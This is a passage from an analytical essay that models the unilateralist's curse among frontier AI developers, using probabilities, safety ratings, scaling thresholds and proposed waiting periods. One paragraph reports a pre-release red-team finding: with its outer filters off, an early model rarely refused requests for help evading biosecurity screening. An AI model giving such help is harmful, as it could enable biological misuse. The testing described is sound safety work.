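Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, and Zuckerberg rejected it. Such public disagreement shows only that developers' errors are not identical or that they want different things, not that they reach their judgments independently. Developers can disagree about whether to coordinate because of their private stakes, even when they agree about the danger.

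Developers whose errors are correlated still disagree quite often. Suppose a step has a true value of zero, so that each developer is equally likely to favour or oppose it. Five independent developers would disagree 94% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.8, they would still disagree 42% of the time, and the public would see an open dispute among companies that make very similar errors.

Comparing developers' estimates cannot reveal an error they all share. Subtracting one estimate from another removes both the true value and the shared error, leaving only the difference between the developers' individual errors. Finding the shared error requires comparing the estimates with what actually happened, which is possible for a forecasting question but much harder for a training run that a company decided against.

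Agreement among developers is also ambiguous evidence of shared error. Amodei's and Musk's published estimates of the chance of catastrophe overlap heavily, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call within hours. They may share a mistake, or the same events of that summer may have led them all to a sound conclusion. Spiro's forecasters also moved in the same direction as the models, apparently because both were moving towards the truth.

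Disagreement in a survey also doesn't reveal any error that the respondents share. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the disagreement was a factor of about 4.6. Treating that as the whole error gave a 29% chance that at least one of five developers would start a training run with ten times the acceptable risk. If the researchers also share an error as large as their disagreement, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, each person's total error is typically a factor of about 8.7, and the chance that someone starts the run rises to 38%.

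Correlated error weakens the curse when it replaces independent error and leaves each developer's accuracy unchanged. In the survey example, the shared error adds to the disagreement already visible, so every developer judges less accurately and the dangerous run becomes more likely.

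## Differences in information and judgment

The calculations so far assume that every developer's errors have the same spread. In practice, one company may test a model for months while another barely tests it, and one may employ people who understand a danger that another has never considered. When developers differ this much, the least accurate one usually decides whether a harmful step goes ahead.

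### One poor judge

Suppose that four of the five developers judge steps well, with an error spread of 0.5, and the fifth judges them badly, with a spread of 2. If a step's true value is −1, each good judge wrongly proceeds 2.3% of the time and the poor judge 30.9% of the time. All five hold back with probability 0.9772^4 × 0.6915, or 63.1%, so at least one developer takes the step 36.9% of the time. The poor judge acts in about 84% of those cases and acts alone in 76%.

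Better judgment at the four careful companies would hardly help. Even if they never made a mistake, the poor judge would still take the step 30.9% of the time. Halving the spread of the poor judge's errors would lower the chance that at least one company takes the step from 36.9% to 23.3%, and matching the others' spread would lower it to 10.9%. An extra safety team therefore does the most good at the company with the worst judgment, though that company may want one the least.

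The chance of 36.9% is well below the 57.8% for five equal judges. The two groups are comparable in one sense, because the squared error spreads average 1 in both. When most of the error is concentrated in one company, fewer companies are likely to make the mistake. For more harmful steps, however, the chance is higher than it is for equal judges.

| True value | Five equal judges (spread 1) | Four good judges (0.5) and one poor judge (2) | Share of the mixed group's mistakes that include the poor judge |
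|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84.2% | 70.0% | 57% |
| −1 | 57.8% | 36.9% | 84% |
| −2 | 10.9% | 15.9% | almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 6.7% | almost 100% |
| −4 | 0.02% | 2.3% | almost 100% |

The two groups are equally likely to act when the true value is about −1.7. At lower values the mixed group is more likely to act, and at −3 it is about ten times as likely. The earlier finding that developers almost never take a step as bad as −3 by mistake therefore holds only if every developer is a reasonable judge.

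A majority vote works very well when a group has a single poor judge. The mixed group would vote for the harmful step only 0.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% if it acted on the plain average of its estimates. The average did better than the vote when the judges were equally good, but one wild estimate can shift an average a lot, whereas it counts as only one vote. Bostrom and colleagues recommend voting partly for this reason. An average that gave more weight to the better judges would do better still, but the developers would first have to agree on who the better judges were.

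### What a poorly informed developer should do

A careful person can still judge badly. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat understood the physics, but his decision depended on German plans, about which he could have known little.

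A developer with weak evidence about a step should rely more on its prior belief, meaning what it already thinks about steps of that kind. Suppose that the true values of such steps are normally distributed with mean m and a standard deviation of 1. If the developer's estimate is x and its error spread is σ, its best guess at the true value is

(x + σ²m) / (1 + σ²).

It should therefore proceed only if its estimate x is greater than −σ²m. If such steps are usually somewhat harmful, with a mean value m of −0.5, a good judge whose errors have a spread σ of 0.5 needs an estimate above 0.125, while a poor judge with a spread of 2 needs one above 2.

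The table shows how often a single developer would take a step worth −1, depending on its error spread and its prior belief.

| Error spread | Naive rule | Prior belief averaging −0.5 | Prior belief averaging +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 40.1% | 1.2% | 96.0% |

The naive rule sets the threshold at zero however weak the evidence is. As a naive developer's information gets worse, its decision approaches a coin toss, so it takes even a harmful step nearly half the time. But a developer with a pessimistic prior belief becomes very unlikely to act when it knows almost nothing. If all five developers in the mixed group used the prior belief averaging −0.5, their chance of taking the step would fall from 36.9% to 11.2%.

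This protection depends on a pessimistic prior. If the five developers expected such steps to be worth +0.5 on average, the poor judge would rely on that optimistic prior, and the group's chance would rise to 73.8%. A company that believes AI progress is generally good could therefore treat a lack of evidence as a reason to go ahead.

A poorly informed developer should also give more weight to its rivals' restraint. Suppose its prior has a mean of zero and it knows that its four well-informed rivals follow the naive rule. If all four have held back, it should act only if its own estimate is about 27 or higher, so in practice it should never act.

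### Who becomes able to act

People who think AI too dangerous tend not to found AI companies, so the developers are not a random sample. Suppose half the variance in each person's error comes from a lasting outlook on AI and half from a new mistake about each step, and that only people with a more optimistic outlook than average build frontier companies. The chance that any one of them wrongly takes a step worth −1 would then rise from 15.9% to 29.2%, and the chance that at least one of five does so would rise from 57.8% to 82.2%.

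That is the same chance as for ten developers chosen at random. The pessimists who stayed out would each have taken the step only 2.5% of the time, so their decision not to build did very little to protect the world.

Selection also makes a vote less reliable. A majority of the five optimists would favour the harmful step 15.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for five developers chosen at random. If five of the pessimists could also vote, and the step needed six votes out of ten, the chance of approval would be under 0.1%. Bostrom and colleagues also see arguments for restricting who can vote. For example, if one of five nations intends to go ahead whatever the result, the other four may reasonably object to letting it vote.

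Low estimates of the risk are probably not the only thing that selects who develops AI, since Musk and Amodei both build it despite their high estimates. Some developers may instead be unusually optimistic about the benefits, or about their own ability to handle the danger. Building a model also teaches a company things that outsiders can't easily learn, so developers could be better informed than abstainers and still be too willing to go ahead.

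### How outsiders rate the developers

Nobody has measured developers' error spreads, but several organisations rate how carefully the companies look for and manage risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave the grades, using public documents, benchmark results and companies' survey answers. Overall scores are on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

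| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

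The risk assessment grade is the most relevant because it covers what a company does to find out whether its model is dangerous. Three companies are tied on that grade, Meta is some way behind, and the others did little that the reviewers could assess. The overall score is less relevant because it also covers watermarks, military contracts and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, none of which shows how accurately the company judges a step.

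The Future of Life Institute is open about the weaknesses of its method. It cannot verify what companies claim, and it often cannot tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey, and four of them took the top four places. Each reviewer also chose how to weight the indicators within each area.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) covers only written policy. It scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so most of them could improve a good deal by copying one another.

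Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This matters for the model because a developer that has not decided what counts as too dangerous will struggle to judge whether a step's value is positive or negative. Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it.

Both ratings put Anthropic first, but Stelling and colleagues scored Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework slightly above Meta's. The ratings' agreement on Anthropic is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Institute used the indicators and evidence that SaferAI, Stelling's organisation, had developed for rating frameworks.

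If the grades did reflect accuracy, more than one of the five developers would be a poor judge. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had an error spread of 0.5, while Meta and xAI each had a spread of 2. The chance that at least one of the five would take a step worth −1 would then be 55.4%, almost as high as with five equal judges. These spreads are invented, though, and a company with poor policies can still have good people making its decisions.

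### Testing before release

Gaps in testing are more direct evidence of poor information. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including no data on whether its model could carry out AI research, and Meta had not tested for manipulation.

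OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model. It said that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Those tests came too late for anyone who thinks the dangerous step is using a model to build the next one.

Outside testers can quickly correct a developer's mistake when they do get access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assesses whether OpenAI's model could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio received access on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. An early version, tested with the separate filters around the model switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all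 of them.

The filters had blocked these requests throughout, so the weakness SecureBio found was in a second line of defence. The example is still useful because OpenAI is tied for the highest grade for risk assessment, yet an outsider found the problem within days. A company with few outside testers probably has more such problems that it doesn't know about.

### Control by one person

Some people attribute the differences between companies to who controls them. They observe that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, each controlled by one person, seem to do worse on safety than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where more people share control. People who end up in sole control of such a company may be unusually risk-seeking or optimistic.

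Even if these owners are no more optimistic than anyone else on average, their companies' policies will vary more, which makes a harmful step more likely in the model. Suppose each of the five developers has an owner who shifts its estimates up or down by 1 with equal probability. The shifts average zero, but the chance that at least one developer takes a step worth −1 rises from 57.8% to 78.0%, because cautious owners cannot stop a reckless one from acting alone.

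A lone decision-maker also loses the benefit of averaging. If one executive's judgment has an error spread of 2, the average of sixteen equally good and independent judgments has a spread of 0.5, the same gap as between the poor judge and the good ones in the first example. But colleagues tend to share errors. With an error correlation of 0.2, averaging sixteen judgments is only as accurate as averaging four independent ones, and the spread falls only to 1.

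However, a frightened sole owner could stop a company at once, while a large organisation might carry on because nobody in it had the power to stop it. If AI development is heading for disaster anyway, more variation makes it more likely that some developer will stop. In the five-developer example, one developer stopping helps little because four rivals remain. It would help a great deal if only that developer could take the step, as when one company reaches a new level of capability well before the rest.

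The Future of Life Institute's scores give only weak support to the claim about one-person control. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek average 0.81, and the other three companies in the comparison average 2.32. If control made no difference, six companies would still split this cleanly by chance one time in twenty, and whoever chose the two groups probably already had an impression of how the companies behaved. The claim also leaves out Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which average 0.69. Alibaba Cloud belongs to a large listed company, so a company can score low without having a single owner.

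Changes in rank over time are also hard to explain by who controls each company. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, while Zuckerberg and Musk stayed in charge. Control is also less widely shared at the leading companies than the claim suggests. The reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent. Nine companies are too few to show that one-person control makes a company's judgment less reliable, though it may well do so.

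### How hard the judgment is

Even well-informed specialists disagree a great deal about AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and AI models judge proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

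Before discussing the proposals with a colleague, researchers agreed about which of two was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% across all judgments, but 68% for judgments that a researcher still held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher saw a large difference in quality, and estimated that experts would agree on 77% of them.

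These figures allow a rough comparison with the model. If every pair has a right answer and researchers make independent mistakes, two researchers who are each right with probability p will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 77% agreement, each is right about 87% of the time, close to the 84.1% in the five-developer example. At 53% agreement, each is right only about 62% of the time, and at least one of five such researchers would be wrong 91% of the time. If the researchers share some of their errors, their true accuracy is lower than these estimates.

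Choosing between two research proposals is a different task from deciding whether to train or release a model. Choosing between proposals may be harder, because many are about equally good, whereas a developer has test results to help it decide. The sample is also small, with ten people from two organisations. The study is stronger evidence that expertise alone does not guarantee a small spread of errors than it is evidence of the size of any developer's spread.

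AI models did worse than the people. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. A developer with poor judgment could not yet compensate by leaving decisions like these to a model.

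Baig and colleagues also examined recordings of the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about earlier work. More care or information would correct these errors. Another 23% of cases came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, which only experiments could settle. But in 21%, the researchers disagreed because they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success, and more information would not settle those disagreements.

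## Choosing how far and how fast to scale

The simple model covers only the decision whether to act, which frontier developers have already made. Many of their decisions are graded, meaning choices of how much or how fast. Their leaders decide how much computing power to put into a training run, how long to test the result and how much research to hand over to AI. People who weigh AI's benefits and dangers differently may all want some AI development and disagree only about how much.

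### When the highest level decides

Suppose that one level of scaling, x*, is best for everyone. Each developer aims for it but misjudges it by an error d, so developer i chooses

xᵢ = x* + dᵢ.

The errors are again independent and normal with a spread of 1. The highest level that anyone chooses sets the outcome for all. This rule suits dangers that come from the most capable model in existence, because a rival's weaker model doesn't reduce them. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a similar dynamic in the industry, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards.

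The group misses the best level by the largest of the n errors. On average this overshoot is

M = n ∫ t f(t) F(t)^(n−1) dt,

where f is the bell curve of the errors. Any of the n developers may have the largest error, t, and the other n − 1 must then have smaller ones. To measure the harm, let the loss be the squared distance from the best level.

| Developers | Average overshoot | Chance of overshooting | Expected loss at the highest level | Expected loss at the average of the estimates |
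|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 87.5% | 1.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 96.9% | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 99.9% | 2.71 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.87 | almost 100% | 3.76 | 0.05 |

The average loss is 1.80 with five developers, 1 with a lone developer, and 0.2 when five developers act on the mean of their estimates. The overshoot grows slowly with the number of developers. Two developers do no worse than one because the higher of two estimates, though too high on average, varies less than a single estimate.

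When developers choose how far to scale, extra developers can spoil a good step, which almost never happens in the simple model. Let the present level be zero and the best level be x*, so that moving to level x is worth x*² − (x − x*)² compared with staying put. If x* is 1, moving to 1 is worth 1, moving to 2 is worth nothing, and moving beyond 2 is worse than not scaling at all. Going beyond 2 takes an error greater than 1, so the probability that at least one of five developers does so is 57.8%, as in the five-developer example. The average result is a loss of 0.80, even though some scaling was a good idea. A lone developer would gain 0.24 on average, and five developers using their average estimate would gain 0.80.

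If the best level is 3, the overshoot loses as much value as before, but the scaling is worth 9 and the five developers still get 7.2 of that. Someone who thinks AI can advance a long way before its dangers outweigh its benefits could therefore accept this model and not worry much about the overshoot.

The squared loss also assumes that a small overshoot does little harm, which not everyone believes. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If there is an edge, the harm depends on whether anyone crosses it, so the graded decision becomes a yes-or-no one again. Someone is then as likely to cross an edge one error spread above the best level as to take a step worth −1 in the simple model.

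As in the simple model, careful developers can correct for this by aiming below their estimates. If all five subtract 1.16, the expected loss falls from 1.80 to 0.45. It falls only to 1.55 if one stops scaling and the other four carry on as before.

Shared errors reduce the overshoot. With an error correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.82 and the expected loss falls to 1.40, though the loss from using the average estimate triples to 0.6. A single inaccurate developer does more damage here than in the simple model. With four developers whose error spread is 0.5 and one whose spread is 2, the expected loss is about 2.2, higher than with five equally accurate developers, because squaring the errors gives large ones more weight.

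### Free driving

A group can also overshoot when nobody has made a mistake. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for the aerosol case in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). Reflective particles might cost only about eight billion dollars a year, so many countries could afford to cool the planet alone. Weitzman described the resulting problem as "free driving", in which the country that wants the most cooling imposes it on everyone else. This is the opposite of free riding, the usual problem in climate policy, in which each country leaves the expensive work of cutting emissions to others.

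In Weitzman's model, country i prefers level xᵢ. Each of its citizens loses λ for every unit by which the actual level y exceeds xᵢ, and 1 − λ for every unit by which y falls short. He assumes λ is more than one half, so an excess is worse than an equal shortfall. Cooling costs nothing, and no country can cancel another's particles. Each country therefore raises the level until it reaches its own preference, and the outcome is the highest xᵢ, which only one country prefers.

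The best level follows from asking who gains and who loses from a small increase. Write F(y) for the share of people whose preferred level is no higher than y. They each lose at the rate λ, and the others each gain at the rate 1 − λ. The total loss stops falling when

λF(y) = (1 − λ)(1 − F(y)), or F(y) = 1 − λ.

If excess is three times as bad as shortfall, λ is 3/4, and the level should stop rising once a quarter of the people have as much as they want. As an example, the table gives the combined losses of one citizen from each of five countries of equal size that prefer levels of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

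| Level | Total loss if excess is three times as bad | Total loss if excess and shortfall are equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 (free driving) | 15 | 10 |

Free driving is always worse than the best level of cooling, but it may still be better than no cooling at all, as Weitzman concedes in a note. That depends on how bad the excess is.

Weitzman's remedy is a vote in which any increase needs a share λ of the votes to pass. If λ is 3/4, a proposal to go from 2 to 4 passes with the support of four countries out of five, but a proposal to go from 4 to 6 fails with the support of only three, so the vote stops at 4, the best level. He proves that this works in general if everyone has the same λ. He chose 3/4 "somewhat arbitrarily" and admitted that the proposal was almost surely naive.

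Voting on the level would also reduce the loss from honest errors. If five developers with the same goal adopted the median of their five estimates, which a majority vote would select, their expected loss would fall from 1.80 to 0.29.

The cost of developing frontier AI keeps most countries and companies out, which limits the number of possible free drivers. But a developer that expects to earn the money back from customers may have no reason to stop at the level that is best for the public.

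### Free driving in the laboratory

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested Weitzman's prediction on 144 University of Bologna students in teams of two. The instructions called the activity "production" and never mentioned the climate. Each team had an ideal level of 2, 6 or 10. In the main part of the experiment, groups of six teams, two with each ideal level, played 15 rounds.

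In every round, each team received 150 units of play money and could produce between 0 and 15 units. Each unit produced cost the team 4, and the team lost another 10 for every unit by which the group's total production differed from the team's own ideal. A team with an ideal of 10 therefore gained from producing more until the total reached 10, whatever the others wanted. The group's combined earnings were highest when the total was 6.

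Production averaged 9.8, and the teams together earned 82% of what they could have earned at the best level, slightly less than the 87% the theory predicts. Teams with an ideal of 10 produced 86% of the total. They also earned about 65% more than teams with an ideal of 2, which had no way to lower production.

In half of the groups, teams could also cancel one another's production. The average total then fell to 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but it varied so much from round to round that the teams hit the best level in only 4.4% of rounds and earned only 34% of the maximum.

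There were only six groups in each version, and the players were students with about 20 euros at stake. Still, the basic result came very close to the prediction. The experiment also isolates the effect of preferences, because everyone knew all the costs and ideal levels, so no team could have overestimated what was good for it. It differs from both models in that the teams' contributions added up, whereas in the models only the highest choice counts. The two most ambitious teams had to guess how much the other would produce, and they split the work exactly in only 37% of cases.

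### Telling error from preference

Error and preference produce the same overshoot but need different remedies. Learning more would lead a developer that has overestimated the best level to aim lower, but it wouldn't change the aim of a free driver or a developer with a large private stake. Only a binding rule or some kind of payment would make either of them stop earlier.

Real developers probably differ in their preferred levels and also misjudge them. If the preferred levels have a spread of s and the errors have a spread of 1, five developers overshoot the average preferred level by an average of 1.16 × √(1 + s²). When s is 1, the overshoot is 1.64. Perfect information would lower it only to 1.16, a reduction of less than a third. A private stake increases the overshoot by moving every developer in the same direction. If five developers share the same public goal but each aims 0.5 above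 it for its own gain, the average overshoot rises from 1.16 to 1.66 and the expected loss from 1.80 to 3.21.

The public argument about the pace of AI contains both kinds of disagreement. Amodei and Lifland disagree about a fact, so at least one of them is wrong. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

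But Amodei also writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A person who gives great weight to patients who will die waiting for a cure could prefer a faster pace than Lifland, even if the two agreed about every risk. Sharing evidence would bring their preferred levels closer but might not make them equal.

### Many small steps

Developers usually scale in steps. They train a somewhat larger model, test it, release it and start on the next. Splitting a large decision into small ones makes the unilateralist's curse worse in some ways and milder in others.

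Repeated reviews give developers more chances to make a mistake, because a decision to hold back lasts only until the next review, while a decision to go ahead is final. If the five developers each reconsider a step worth −1 five times, with a fresh error each time, the chance that someone takes it rises from 57.8% to 98.7%. But people don't form a wholly new opinion at every review. With a correlation of 0.5 between a developer's successive errors, the chance is about 93%. It stays at 57.8% only if nobody ever changes their mind.

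Dividing a step into parts also makes harm more likely. For example, a programme of scaling worth −1 in total might be cut into ten parts worth −0.1 each. If the errors about the parts are independent and add up to the same uncertainty about the whole, each part has an error spread of 0.32. At least one of the five developers then wrongly approves any given part 90.5% of the time. The expected loss is 0.91, compared with 0.58 if they judged the programme as a whole. The loss is smaller in that case because each developer's errors about different parts partly cancel out, whereas a part judged separately goes ahead whenever the developer most optimistic about it approves.

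Learning has the opposite effect. If the developers stop partway and what they observe there halves the spread of their errors, the average overshoot from that point on falls to 0.58 and the expected loss to 0.45. This is the best argument for scaling gradually, but it requires that the stopping point is still below the best level, any danger becomes visible before the next step, and every developer stops. A developer that skips the pause because its estimate is high will set the level before the others have learned anything.

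Small increments can also hide a large total increase if each model is compared only with the one before. For example, a rule might require a full assessment whenever a model uses at least four times the computing power of its predecessor. A developer that doubles computing power with each new model would reach 64 times the original amount after six doublings without ever triggering the rule. If each model were instead compared with the last one assessed, every second doubling would trigger an assessment.

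annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, builds this protection into a proposed rule for new models. The rule covers a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its testing period. Anthropic's policy has a similar safeguard. The company must publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Both rules still depend on someone deciding what counts as "substantially" or "significantly".

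### Thresholds and testing intervals

Developers choose points in a continuous process at which to assess it and make decisions. One kind is a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic lists four thresholds, of which two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research.

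The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to draw such a line. It is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if Anthropic finds that AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. Progress has doubled in speed when one year brings as much as two did before. For example, if effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) normally grew by a factor of 9 in a year, it would now grow by a factor of 81. The baseline is the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

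Progress at 1.9 times the old pace therefore does not meet this second test, although it can hardly be much safer than progress at twice the old pace. In July 2026 Anthropic also decided not to count cases where progress would have slowed without AI but stayed constant because of it. That was its second revision of the threshold in about three months, and it acknowledged that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

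Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered levels and originally promised to define the tests for the next level by the time it built models at the current one. It dropped that promise in March 2025 because "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to one dangerous ability and far from another, so there may be no single moment when it moves up a level.

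A threshold can still be useful because a company sets it before it has a finished product to sell. But it doesn't remove the curse. If five developers test similar models that exceed a threshold by one error spread, at least one developer will probably miss the danger, with the same odds as in the five-developer example. A safety margin would help, just as a higher threshold helps careful developers in the simple model. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, which the company removed in 2024, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

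Developers must also decide how often to test. In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model. The time limit had been three months, which Anthropic said had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. Its current policy requires a general report on risks every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models in between.

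In the unilateralist's curse model, fewer but better tests can be the right choice. If five developers each judge a step whose true value is −1 twice, with an error spread of 1, at least one of them goes ahead 82.2% of the time. If they each judge it once with an error spread of 0.5, at least one goes ahead 10.9% of the time. But when tests are further apart, an AI model's abilities grow more before anyone checks them, and this matters more when progress is fast. Models improved less in six months of 2024 than in six months of 2026.

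### A waiting period between models

In November 2026 Amodei proposed another kind of decision point. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could make it much longer. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei objects to treating recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, as something that either happens or does not. Developers have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations. At the other extreme, models might design their successors without any human understanding the work. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between these two extremes.

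Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. He said the delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic had separately postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

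Critics replied that these measures would buy little time. Two groups estimated the delays with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

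Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research continues during the waiting period with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. They point out that a 126-day delay is far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. His estimates are very uncertain, and the two analyses agree partly because they use the same model.

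Häggström calculated more simply that if six more generations of models remain before a point of no return, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. That is more than twice what the simulations give, because he generously assumed that all progress stops during each wait. He still thought the offer was hopelessly inadequate. He also criticised Amodei for not adopting the longer wait without a guarantee that rivals would do the same, since he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so.

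How much one company can achieve by slowing down alone depends on whether it sets the highest level. If a developer picked at random from five withdraws, the average overshoot falls from 1.16 to 1.03. If the developer with the highest level withdraws, the second-highest level determines the outcome, and the average overshoot falls to 0.50 and the expected loss from 1.80 to 0.56. The case for Häggström's demand is therefore much stronger when it is addressed to the fastest developer than to the others.

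The effect could be larger still if rivals speed up to keep pace with the leader, which the graded model leaves out. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that a leader can also pull its rivals towards better safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that this benefit justifies the acceleration, because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

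The design of the wait matters as well as its length. annawang would start the wait when a developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. It would last 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90, and the developer could keep training the model in the meantime. If the rule stopped training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would pile up unused. The next model might then be a bigger jump, with less chance to learn between steps.

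Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. Such a limit directly restricts the level of scaling, and a regulator could enforce it without first judging what a model can do. He would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

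In the graded model, a limit can be too strict as well as too loose. With five developers and a squared loss, the best rule lowers everyone's level by 1.16, and a rule that lowers it by 2.33 does as much harm as no rule. The best reduction is larger if going too far is worse than stopping short. If a unit of excess does three times as much harm as a unit of shortfall, as in Weitzman's proposal, the best reduction is 1.59, and if it does ten times as much harm, 2.08.

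## Steps that can be undone and steps that cannot

A developer that scales too far can sometimes go back, which makes the curse milder. Bostrom and colleagues explain that some of the curse remains because undoing a mistake takes resources, harm can occur before anyone notices it, and actors who disagree may keep doing and undoing the same thing. They don't quantify these effects, but the simple model can include them.

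### What a mistake costs if someone can reverse it

Let D be the harm that a step does if it stays in place, which is −V*. Let q be the chance that someone notices the harm and the developer then reverses the step. Let h be the harm done before the reversal and k the cost of the reversal itself. If P is the chance that at least one developer takes the step, the expected loss is

P × [q(h + k) + (1 − q)D].

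In the five-developer example, P is 0.578 and D is 1, so an irreversible step has an expected loss of 0.578. If someone discovers the harm 90% of the time, and reversal then limits the total loss, h + k, to 0.3, the average loss from taking the step is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.37. The expected loss falls to 0.578 × 0.37, or about 0.21.

| Chance of notice and reversal | Total cost 0.1 if reversed | Total cost 0.3 if reversed | Total cost 0.6 if reversed |
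|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.578 |
| 50% | 0.318 | 0.376 | 0.463 |
| 90% | 0.110 | 0.214 | 0.370 |
| 100% | 0.058 | 0.174 | 0.347 |

These figures assume that being able to reverse a step doesn't make developers more willing to take it. If they all lowered their threshold from 0 to −1, at least one would take the step 96.9% of the time. With the 90% chance of reversal, the expected loss would be 0.36, still below 0.578. But if the real chance of reversal were 50%, the loss would be 0.63, and the developers would have done better if they had believed the step was permanent.

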